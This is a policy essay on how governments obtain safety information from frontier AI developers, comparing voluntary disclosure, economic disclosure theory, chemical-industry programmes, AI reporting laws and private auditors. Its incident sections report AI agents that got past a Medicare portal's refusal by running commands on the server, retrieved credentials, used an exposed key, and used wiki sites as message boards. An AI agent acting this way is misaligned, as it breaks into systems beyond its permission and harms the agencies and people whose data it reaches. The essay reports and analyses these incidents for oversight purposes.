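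The legislature can ask to see the assessments withheld from the public. Cleared committee staff could read them, including earlier drafts, and question the evaluators without political appointees in the room. But legislators have other business, and AI companies lobby them too. In September 2026, just before a recess that would last through the midterm elections, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to take up AI legislation immediately, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. If the law required regular reviews, oversight would depend less on whether AI was in the news.

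### When the state can punish refusal

An arrangement is voluntary if a company that declines ends up in the same position as one that was never asked. If declining means losing government contracts or the right to sell abroad, the request was a threat. The June order forbids officials to use the testing framework as a licence, but it leaves the government's other powers over AI companies intact.

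Anthropic faced two of those powers in 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use its models for any lawful purpose, and argued that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans, and said current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. A judge found the blacklisting unlawful, according to TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*.

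In the summer's dispute, the administration considered Mythos 5 too dangerous to release and forced Anthropic to suspend access to that model and Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, TecnoAndroid reported. Anthropic had already made the models available, so it evidently thought its safeguards were good enough. The Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff later pressed the Commerce Department to help reopen access, according to Transformer.

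Neither dispute began with a refusal to share information. The Pentagon dispute was about terms of use, and the centre had apparently tested one of the models shortly before the export controls. Imposing controls after a company has cooperated could harm candour more than punishing a refusal, because it suggests that cooperation offers no protection. The five senators saw a related danger that companies would overcorrect in response to a "black-box" process, and noted that OpenAI had limited access to GPT-5.6 after talking to the administration.

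A simple calculation shows how this could affect a company that finds a worrying capability. Let *p* be the chance that the government restricts the model if the company reports the finding, and *q* the chance that it does so anyway because its own testers discover the problem. *L* is the cost of a restriction, and *B* is the value of the government's help in fixing the fault. On financial grounds alone, the company should report the finding if:

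*B* > (*p* − *q*) × *L*

Suppose a restriction would cost 500 million dollars and the government's help is worth 10 million. If *p* is 10% and *q* is 1%, reporting adds an expected 45 million dollars in costs, and the company is better off staying silent. If clear rules on restrictions cut *p* to 2%, the added cost falls to 5 million and reporting pays. Better government testers have the same effect if they raise *q* to 9% while *p* stays at 10%. Real companies also care about their reputations and about preventing harm, so some will report at a loss.

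There is no public sign that Anthropic has stopped sharing models with the government. It signed the September accord and attended the December meeting. It may have done so out of goodwill, or because it couldn't risk another dispute. A company in that position can tell its engineers to put less in writing while still attending every meeting.

A government can make cooperation safer by keeping the testing office away from decisions about contracts and export controls. The office would still have to pass on evidence of serious danger, but under criteria the companies had seen beforehand. Any official who then restricted a model would give the developer written reasons and a chance to reply. The government should also promise in writing that a company can decline a request without losing contracts, and an independent inspector should be able to investigate any breach.

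## What companies withhold, delay or never offer

Even a company with nothing to fear from the government may withhold a bad result. Economists have studied this choice since the early 1980s, mainly for sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. Their models help a government office decide what to infer when a company sends nothing.

### Reading a company's silence

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that a seller can't hide poor quality by staying silent if it knows the quality, can prove it at no cost, and faces buyers who know both of these things.

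If many firms' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and none of them discloses it, buyers assume the average, 50, so every firm above 50 gains by proving its quality. Once those firms disclose, buyers lower their estimate for the rest to 25, which gives firms between 25 and 50 a reason to disclose too. This continues until only the worst firm has nothing to gain, and buyers treat any silent firm as the worst.

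Verrecchia (1983) showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* that the chain breaks if disclosure costs something, for example because competitors learn from it. Suppose it costs 10. A firm then discloses only if its quality minus 10 is more than the average quality of the silent firms. If every firm below a threshold *t* stays silent, their average is *t*/2, and a firm exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

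*t* − 10 = *t*/2, so *t* = 20

The worst fifth of firms stay silent, and buyers value each of them at 10. A firm with a quality of 15 would be left with 5 after paying the disclosure cost of 10, so it prefers to stay silent. In this example, the quality below which firms stay silent is always twice the cost, so a cost of 20 would silence two-fifths of them. An office that lowers this cost, for instance by keeping secrets well, should therefore hear from more of the companies with poor results.

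Buyers in both models know that the firm has something to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, dropped that assumption. In a version of his model with the same firms and free disclosure, suppose half the firms have never tested their quality and can't prove that they haven't. The untested firms average 50, and tested firms with poor results can hide among them. A tested firm now stays silent if its quality is below the average of this mixed group:

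*t* = (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × *t*/100 × *t*/2) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × *t*/100), so *t* ≈ 41

Two-fifths of the tested firms hide their results even though disclosure costs them nothing. If four-fifths of all firms have run the test, the threshold for disclosure falls to about 31.

An AI office is often in the same position as these buyers. If a company sends no biology results for a new model, it may have got a bad result, got a reassuring one and not bothered to report it, or never run the test. The office can't tell which unless it knows what the company had to send. Its first request should therefore be a list of the evaluations the company has run and the models its staff are using, with dates but no results. The list takes little effort to provide, and it lets officials ask about each gap.

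The models fit governments badly in other ways. A buyer who suspects the worst of a silent company can pay less, but a testing office has no price to lower. It may also need the company's goodwill for the next AI model. "Quality" is ambiguous too. A high score on hacking tasks is good news for a company selling a security product but alarming to a security official, so the company may want to advertise the skill while playing down the danger. And the harm a company risks by disclosing an AI finding isn't fixed, because a more serious finding carries a greater risk of lawsuits or restrictions.

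People tend to be too trusting, even when silence is informative. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the theory in laboratory experiments for *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* Players who received no report overestimated the number the other player was hiding, so players with low numbers often gained by hiding them. Officials who have friendly weekly calls with a company may well make the same mistake.

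### The early access of 2023 and 2024

The British promises of 2023 show that it can be hard to establish even what a company agreed to send. In a speech at the Bletchley summit on 2 November, published by the UK government (2023), Sunak pointed out that until then only the developers had tested the safety of new models. He announced that governments and companies would now test them together before release.

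In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all failed to share models with the UK institute before deployment, according to a summary of the report by the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Of the leading companies, only Google DeepMind had given access in advance. By then Anthropic had released Claude 3, the most powerful language model available to the public at the time.

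Jack Clark of Anthropic replied that testing before release was hard to carry out. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies couldn't jump through hoops in every country, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. These difficulties are real, since a company that gives ten governments access to an unreleased model has ten chances of a leak and ten sets of questions to answer before launch. But in early 2024 Britain was asking for access to a handful of models, and Google DeepMind had managed to provide it.

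It is less clear that anyone broke a promise, because neither the government nor the companies published the text of a commitment. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* lists Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic as the companies that committed to pre-release access. Meta isn't on that list, though it was one of the companies accused of failing to deliver. Other accounts of the summit name a larger group, including Meta, but say these companies agreed to "deepen" the access they already gave, which a company could do without sharing any unreleased models.

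Access later improved. Haven reported that Anthropic had followed through by June 2024, and the AI Security Institute later wrote that it had conducted several pre-deployment tests. The episode was mostly a delay, although the institute's new staff lost months in which they could have been practising on unreleased models. One published sentence naming the companies, the kind of model and the number of days before release would have made it clear who was late.

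### Scores for the White House and Seoul commitments

The American commitments of 2023 are easier to check, because the White House published them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that had signed. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company offers rewards to people who report flaws. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their colleagues.

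OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. The average was 53%. Apple scored lowest with 13.3%, but it signed only in July 2024 and so had much less time than the others. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of them scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be right, because the other five companies each met at most two of the three indicators, so the average can't be higher than 20.8%.

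Wang and colleagues credited only two of the 16 companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, with giving the government non-public information. All 16 belonged to a consortium run by the US centre, but membership didn't count because there was no evidence that companies told the government anything confidential through it.

That score may understate or overstate what companies shared. The researchers accepted only evidence that the companies had published themselves, so a company that sent test results to the government privately would score zero. Google got no credit, even though Google DeepMind had been letting the UK institute test its most capable models since November 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for signing memoranda that permit access, regardless of what they then supplied. The indicator therefore shows which companies had a public, formal arrangement, and an office that wants to know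 what companies delivered has to keep its own records. It could publish some of them, such as the number of days of access each company gave before each release.

At the Seoul summit of May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would handle severe risks from their models. They also agreed to give trusted bodies, including their home governments, details too sensitive to publish, "as appropriate". That qualifier lets each company decide what to share, and a country with no frontier developer of its own gains little from the mention of home governments.

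By late 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in older safety-critical industries, such as whether a company sets a numerical limit on the risk it will accept. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52%, which means much of the available improvement required no new ideas. These scores can't be compared with those for the White House commitments, because this study applied a demanding outside standard to written plans, while Wang and colleagues checked whether companies had taken the actions they promised. Neither study measured how much governments learned.

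### Developers outside the agreements

Meta and Amazon have no announced agreements with the US government, although both made the White House commitments and belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Five other developers do, and Britain has announced arrangements with all of them except xAI. Either government may also have arrangements that it has not made public.

The larger gap is among foreign developers. The French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu both signed the Seoul commitments, but neither was among the twelve companies with published frameworks. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, are not among the announced partners of either institute. A Chinese company that gave American officials an unreleased model could get into serious trouble at home, so by the logic of the economic model, its silence is almost no evidence of how dangerous the AI is.

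An office can still learn from many of these developers' models, because the developers often publish the weights. The US centre tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 by running downloaded copies on its own computers. Open-weight models are probably the best ones for a new office with no agreements to practise on.

But the office gets the model on the same day as everyone else. If it finds that the model gives useful help with a toxin, nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded. The office also doesn't learn how much computing power the developer used, what stronger model the developer's staff are using, or what went wrong during training. And if an emergency involves the model, the office will have no contact at the developer to call.

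An office can partly fill these gaps by asking cooperative developers what they have noticed about their rivals' open models, and by watching chip purchases and published research. It should also tell ministers what share of the leading models it has examined before release (for example, 12 of the 20 most capable models released that year), which is more honest than reporting only that all its partners cooperated.

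### The Medicare breach

A company that cooperates can still take months to report something important. On 18 June 2026 (the morning of 19 June in Australia), OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it didn't intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards on its public products. One task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model was supposed to use published statistics.

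The agent first tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal refused to provide some of the information, the agent found a way to run its own commands on the server. It retrieved statistics and internal files, and wrote files to the server. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records, and that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

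OpenAI discovered the breach during a review of old training and evaluation records that it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August. The company notified Australia on 10 September, 29 days later and 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address where the public reports security flaws.

Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, didn't notice the email for almost 36 hours. It confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The offices of the prime minister and other senior ministers learned of the breach on 19 September. Australia's AI Safety Institute also learned of it that day, after a minister's adviser asked whether anyone had involved the institute. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese,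 told the public a few days later and said he was deeply disappointed by the company's delay.

OpenAI first said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the company had wanted to understand more before speaking to those affected. He said it had since learned that it was better to report early with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Asked why nobody had called a minister, he said staff had seen a technical problem and looked for technical contacts, KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks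 ‘not good enough’* reported. The company had been trying to devise its own standard for voluntary notification and should have consulted more people.

The extra month didn't make OpenAI's report accurate, although wanting to check the facts first is reasonable, since a false alarm wastes an agency's time. OpenAI wrote in its email of 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or keys), and officials repeated this in a briefing for their minister on 18 September. Ten days later, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, in a statement reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). A short warning in August, marked as provisional, would have let Services Australia close the portal and search its own logs while OpenAI kept investigating.

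Marles also described the agents' visits to three other Australian sites as "entirely normal" and said they had accessed only public information. According to OpenAI's later statement, its agents had used an exposed access key to query the reporting system of a health agency in Victoria, and it was unclear how much of what they retrieved should have been open to them. A government that relies on a company's account of such incidents needs to be prepared to correct its own public statements.

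Even so, voluntary disclosure gave Australia information it would probably not have had otherwise. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email. The search that found the breach is also far beyond most governments' means. OpenAI said it was spending more than 500,000 dollars a day to examine about 50 petabytes of records. At that rate, a year would cost over 180 million dollars, about twice the UK institute's annual budget. By October the company had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents.

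OpenAI made one of those disclosures only after journalists had reported that a swarm of its agents had taken over a German site. On 5 September it acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards. The company said that such incidents needed more transparency, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). By then it had known about the Medicare breach for more than three weeks and had not told Australia. Fortune (2026) noted that no American law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident.

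By contrast, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the inquiry that the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of Australian government sites, and that it would have reported one "within a matter of days or sooner", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Nobody outside Anthropic has checked that search, and the promise to report quickly is untested in Australia.

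OpenAI's record has improved. Kwon said that the company now monitors models in real time during training, and that it had alerted the state government of New South Wales to another incident within 48 hours. Governments also have a part in fixing the problem. Wasil and colleagues recommended in 2024 that the US government staff at least one hotline with people trained to recognise an AI emergency. In their scenario, a company loses control of its research and worried employees don't know whom in government to contact. OpenAI's security team acted as if it had much the same problem in September. Sending every large developer the telephone number of a duty officer at the AI Safety Institute in advance would have cost almost nothing and could have saved Australia several of the nine days between the email and the call to the prime minister's office.

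### Two programmes in the chemical industry

Voluntary disclosure in AI is only a few years old, so researchers can't yet say much about its long-term effects. They know more about voluntary environmental programmes in the chemical industry, where they have compared companies that joined with companies that didn't.

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canada's chemical trade association started a programme called Responsible Care the following year, and its American counterpart adopted it in 1988. Members promised to follow codes on subjects such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. In the 1990s the American association relied largely on its members' reports about themselves.

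Researchers could check the results using data collected under a separate law. Since the late 1980s, American plants above a certain size have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory, whether or not their owners belong to any programme. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, weighted each plant's releases by toxicity and compared plants of similar size in the same industry. The companies that joined Responsible Care had been dirtier than average to begin with, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members.

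Such a comparison can mislead because the companies that join may differ from the rest in ways that also affect pollution. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this by using factors that influence a company's decision to join but shouldn't affect its emissions directly. They studied almost 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%, but in a companion study they found that it reduced accidents. The results may differ because an explosion at one company damages the whole industry's reputation, which gave members a strong interest in preventing each other's accidents, while few people notice a gradual rise in emissions.

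The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran the other programme, called 33/50, itself. In 1991 it asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies took part, and the country met the second target a year early. But the agency measured the cuts from 1988, three years before the programme began, so the programme could not have caused all of them.

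Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, compared chemical companies that joined the programme with others that didn't, after estimating which kinds of company were likely to join. They concluded that taking part had reduced releases between 1991 and 1993. Later studies were less favourable. Two of the programme's 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer, and the law was already phasing them out. When Gamper-Rabindran (2006) excluded these two in *Did the EPA's Voluntary Industrial Toxics Program Reduce Emissions?*, she no longer found a reduction in the chemical industry. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?*, attributed the participants' cuts to a trend that had started before the programme.

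Two of these findings should worry an AI office. Companies with poor records may join a voluntary programme partly to protect their reputations, so membership is weak evidence of good behaviour. A company's progress after signing may also have nothing to do with the agreement. A developer that already publishes its safety tests will look cooperative under any agreement, so the office should count as a gain only the information it wouldn't have received anyway.

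The comparison has limits, because the chemical programmes tried to change what companies did, whereas a testing office also wants to learn from them. It can learn a good deal from a developer with poor safeguards, perhaps more than from one with excellent safeguards. Cutting emissions may also require new equipment at dozens of plants, while sending a test report mostly takes staff time and willingness to accept legal and commercial risk. A disclosure programme could therefore succeed even though Responsible Care failed to cut pollution. The accident results are closer to the AI case, since one developer's disaster could bring restrictions on all developers.

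Researchers are unlikely to settle the question with the same methods. The chemical studies covered hundreds of companies or thousands of plants, while there are only a few leading AI developers, and most of the American ones have already joined. No common register of AI incidents covers both members and non-members. OpenAI's hundred notifications and Anthropic's clean search in Australia come from different records, which each company examined by its own methods, so they don't show which company has the safer agents.

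An office can build a modest substitute without anyone's cooperation by running the same safeguard tests on every leading developer's public model in the week after release, whether or not the company has an agreement, and repeating them for several years. The results could show whether the companies that disclose the most also release models whose safeguards hold up better, and the office wouldn't have to rely on the companies' own claims. With perhaps ten developers, the results could never show that an agreement had caused an improvement.

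## Legal duties and private auditors compared with voluntary disclosure

A legal duty to report makes a company's silence easier to interpret. If no report arrives, either nothing reportable has happened or the company has broken the law. The European Union and three American states have passed laws imposing such duties on frontier developers, and Congress is considering several more.

### What the law requires

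President Biden's executive order of October 2023 created the first American reporting duty for AI developers. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Schuett and colleagues noted that the order's general threshold, 10²⁶ operations, was more than any developer had yet used to train a model. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but Trump revoked the order before the department had finished the rule. Officials never had regular compulsory reports to learn from.

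The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower. According to the European Commission, developers have had to comply since August 2025 and must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Most have also signed a code of practice that replaces the Act's vague deadline for incident reports with specific ones, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

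The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the Commission's new powers, which include demanding documents, obtaining access to models, ordering corrective measures and imposing fines. The EU AI Act Newsletter adds that in extreme cases the Commission can have a model withdrawn from the market. But it can evaluate a model only if the company's documents don't settle whether the company has complied, or if it is investigating a systemic risk.

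Article 101 of the EU AI Act applies the full maximum fine of 3% of turnover to companies that refuse to provide information or access, so a company cannot lower its maximum fine by refusing to answer instead of admitting a breach. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* incorrectly gives a lower maximum for these refusals, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million.

| Rule | Who reports | What, and when | To whom | Maximum penalty |
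|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked January 2025) | Companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations | Training plans, security of weights, safety test results; quarterly under the proposed rule | Commerce Department | $10,000 and a year in prison for wilful refusal |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Notice of a qualifying model within two weeks; serious incidents without undue delay; documents on request | The Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
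| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; larger companies also summarise the risks of internal use, normally every three months | Office of Emergency Services; urgent reports to a suitable authority | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

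Illinois's SB 315 is a third state law of the same type. In July 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which could override all three laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office names the three laws as the bill's targets. The bill would bar states from imposing their own new duties on frontier developers for transparency, audits and incident reports. Developers would report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

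How much expertise a government gains from disclosures depends partly on which agency receives them. California's Office of Emergency Services deals mostly with wildfires, earthquakes and floods, and New York's Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers. Every three months, California should receive a summary of the risks from models that companies use internally, a subject British officials have struggled to learn about. The state will gain very little technical capacity from these summaries unless it hires people who can question them or passes them to someone who can.

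What developers must report also depends on how each law defines an incident. Under SB 53, a developer that loses control of a model has to report it only if someone dies or is injured. OpenAI's Medicare breach injured nobody, so a similar breach in California would probably not have been reportable on that ground. According to its summary, the FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control. Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, but it excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach, disclosed two days before the bill's introduction, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

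### The first European requests

In late August 2026, the Commission sent its first requests for information under the Act to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The requests followed several hacking incidents that involved models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The Act's confidentiality rules cover the companies' answers, so outsiders may never learn exactly what the companies sent.

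The requests reached far more companies than either institute's voluntary agreements, but the Commission's safety unit had fewer than 40 people to handle the replies. If one official needed 20 working days to read and check a company's answers, 30 sets would take 600 days, or a year's work for three officials, which is manageable. But fully testing one model from each company would occupy nearly the whole unit, because 30 reviews at the 240 person-days assumed earlier would take 7,200 days, or a year's work for 36 evaluators.

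Between August 2025 and August 2026, the European Commission's staff received information from developers and held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with them about assessing and reducing risk. Developers had a legal duty during that year, but the Commission could not yet enforce it, so officials and companies had to cooperate. These talks may have taught officials more than the formal requests will, although the companies knew throughout that fines were coming.

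### How the two kinds of disclosure compare

Legal duties clearly do better on coverage, because they can reach a developer that does business in the jurisdiction even if it declines to join a voluntary arrangement. Such a developer may be the one that most needs watching. Meta, for example, has no announced agreement with the US centre, but it must comply with SB 53 if it trains a large enough model. European law is weaker on models that never go on sale, because most of its duties apply to models a company places on the European market.

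The law can set a deadline for reporting, but a willing company can report sooner. A 15-day deadline would have brought Australia's warning of the Medicare breach two weeks earlier. OpenAI's later report to New South Wales had no legal deadline, yet it came at least a day sooner than New York's 72-hour limit would have required. Voluntary access is also usually faster before a model's release, since most of the legal duties concern incidents or documents and don't require a company to hand over an unfinished model.

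Voluntary disclosure has also gone much deeper than mandatory disclosure. State laws require only summaries and incident reports, whereas the UK institute spent months working with OpenAI on the company's safeguards. The European power to evaluate a model could hardly produce such close cooperation, because a company can comply by giving the testers an account and answering their questions by letter.

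Disclosure required by law is more reliable than voluntary disclosure in two respects. The Commission can fine a company that sends it false or misleading information, whereas Australia could only complain when OpenAI's account of what its agent had taken turned out to be wrong. A statute also can't be cancelled by a minister's phone call, as Britain's access to American models was for a while. Executive orders are much less secure than statutes, as the revocation of Biden's order showed, and Congress could still override the state laws.

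Mandatory reporting requires more staff for routine work, because a company that has met a deadline is entitled to expect someone to read its report. Staff also have to chase late reports, judge excuses and prepare penalties that will survive in court. Voluntary testing requires fewer lawyers and more evaluators, and the office can postpone a review if its staff are busy. An office doing both with the same twenty people will probably put the legal deadlines first and let its testing skills decline.

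### Does compulsion produce only the minimum?

Opponents of legal duties often argue that companies share information freely until a law specifies what to send, then send only what it requires. Mulani and Whittlestone raised a similar concern in 2023. The argument depends on why a company was volunteering information.

A developer that disclosed voluntarily to show that no law was necessary loses that reason once a law passes. It still has reason to disclose if it wants skilled outsiders to find flaws before criminals do, or wants to look responsible to customers. For example, a duty to report incidents in California would not make the UK institute's findings any less useful to OpenAI.

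Events in 2026 suggest that a legal minimum and voluntary sharing can coexist. In the months after SB 53 took effect on 1 January, developers opened internal models to METR, signed new agreements with the US centre and kept supplying private data to the UK institute. But SB 53 requires little of developers, so this is weaker evidence that they would keep sharing voluntarily under a demanding law.

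Aviation has a longer record with a stricter rule. American airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident immediately, yet NASA's voluntary scheme for lesser events still receives many reports, partly because those reports go to a different body.

Developers have more reason to hold back when the officials they cooperate with can also fine them. According to Lawfare, if a developer offers a commitment during a dialogue with the Commission over a systemic risk, the Commission can make it legally binding and close the matter. This gives the company certainty, but its lawyers will want to approve every offer before an engineer mentions it, because a remark such as "we could probably test for that every week" might become a weekly obligation.

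So compulsion can reduce candour, mainly in conversations that might lead to penalties. This is another reason to keep a testing office separate from an enforcement office, but it doesn't justify leaving serious incidents unreported.

### Whether voluntary arrangements should come first

People who want to start with voluntary arrangements say a government must understand frontier AI before it can regulate it well. Their opponents say this learning period never ends, and that companies meanwhile decide what officials may see. Rep. Josh Gottheimer (D-N.J.), one of these opponents, argued in November that voluntary testing can't replace national security oversight, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

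The first group's best evidence comes from Britain. The UK institute has repeatedly found that its tests were too easy or that it had underestimated progress. If a 2023 law had required a passing or failing score on the institute's early cyber tasks, it would have been out of date within two years. The Kill Switch Act's definitions also suggest that legislators can miss an important case even when it is in the news that week.

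However, Britain has had voluntary access for more than three years without turning what it learned into a legal duty, which shows that learning what a rule should contain is not enough to produce one. The institute's planned standards on monitoring and openness are also voluntary. This doesn't prove that voluntary access caused the delay, since governments postpone laws for many reasons, including to attract investment.

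In the United States, the companies' influence on the terms is easier to see. Trump reportedly narrowed his June order after technology executives objected, and the final version ruled out licensing. Large developers have not opposed every duty, though. Rep. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said that both they and safety advocates support disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Companies may well prefer one national law to three state laws, especially if they can help write it.

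Europe legislated first, but its safety unit's slow hiring showed that a law does not automatically bring in staff. Officials with established powers can move faster. PYMNTS reported that the European Central Bank (ECB) gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to explain how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks. The ECB already had supervisors who knew those banks, so it could ask a useful question without waiting for an AI law.

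To resolve the dispute, Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments first require developers to follow broad safety principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and urgently build up regulatory capacity. More specific rules would come later. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators can judge a company's practices before they know enough to prescribe better ones, and that developers can cope with some uncertainty. The second assumption may not hold for a small developer without a legal department.

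A government can extend their approach by treating each kind of information separately. It needs little expertise to require a list of the models a company is using internally, or a quick report when an AI agent breaks into someone else's system, but it needs much more to specify which biology test a model must pass. The government can therefore make the simple disclosures compulsory early, and keep access to chains of thought and models with reduced safeguards voluntary until officials know what to ask for.

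A legal duty to disclose is justified when an important developer stays outside the voluntary arrangement, or when companies inside it report serious events late. Officials should also be able to define the information clearly enough that two companies would interpret the request the same way, and they need staff to act on the answers. Incident reporting already meets the first two of these three tests. Two years of voluntary reports, including near misses, would help officials meet the third, but they don't need to wait that long to require reports of actual break-ins.

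The case for requiring incident reports is especially strong because victims often can't report what happened, and only the developer has the logs. PYMNTS noted that some of the organisations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into during testing never noticed. Officials can also learn from such reports how models fail outside a test. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Stanford law professor Daniel Ho made this argument to Congress and urged it to combine checks before release with adverse-event reporting so that government could learn as the technology changed.

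Model access is further from meeting the conditions. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate each model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the company would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the agency missed the deadline, the company could release the model anyway. An understaffed agency might therefore finish only a few reviews, despite having the legal right to examine every model.

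### Private evaluators and the White House Accord

A government can also leave the examination to private firms. On 29 September 2026 leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to strengthen internal controls and use outside auditors. PYMNTS reported that the Accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish audit results. By November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, according to AP.

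Earlier that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed his company to admitting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators are outside specialists who work within a developer and follow its models over time, instead of arriving a few weeks before a launch. Unlike a government tester with an account on the company's server, they could see how staff use a model internally, ask why a test was abandoned and notice when practice differs from the written safety policy.

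The public can gain from this if the evaluators are free to publish. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack gave outsiders a detailed account of the agents' behaviour when the US centre had stopped releasing its own assessments. But developers can limit the evaluators' access or end the arrangement, as AP pointed out. An evaluator that gets most of its income from two or three developers also has reasons to soften its criticism of them, as does a government tester who hopes to work for one of them.

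Even an excellent private audit may teach the government very little because, as with contracted-out testing, the people who do the work gain the expertise. Officials receive a report, perhaps with sections removed, and can't tell which experiments failed or what the auditor decided not to pursue. Gottheimer adds that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, which matters most for tests that involve nuclear or intelligence secrets.

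The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, to hire a licensed private verifier. The verifier could inspect a developer's unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model.

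Fathom (2026), the non-profit that developed the idea, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than a legislature can rewrite a law. The government would revoke the licences of verifiers whose work proved inadequate. Fathom also wants officials to have more ways to intervene before a catastrophe is imminent. Competition may not improve verification, however, because developers choose their verifiers and may prefer ones that find fewer problems. The bill does require an annual report to Congress on whether verifiers are independent of the industry.

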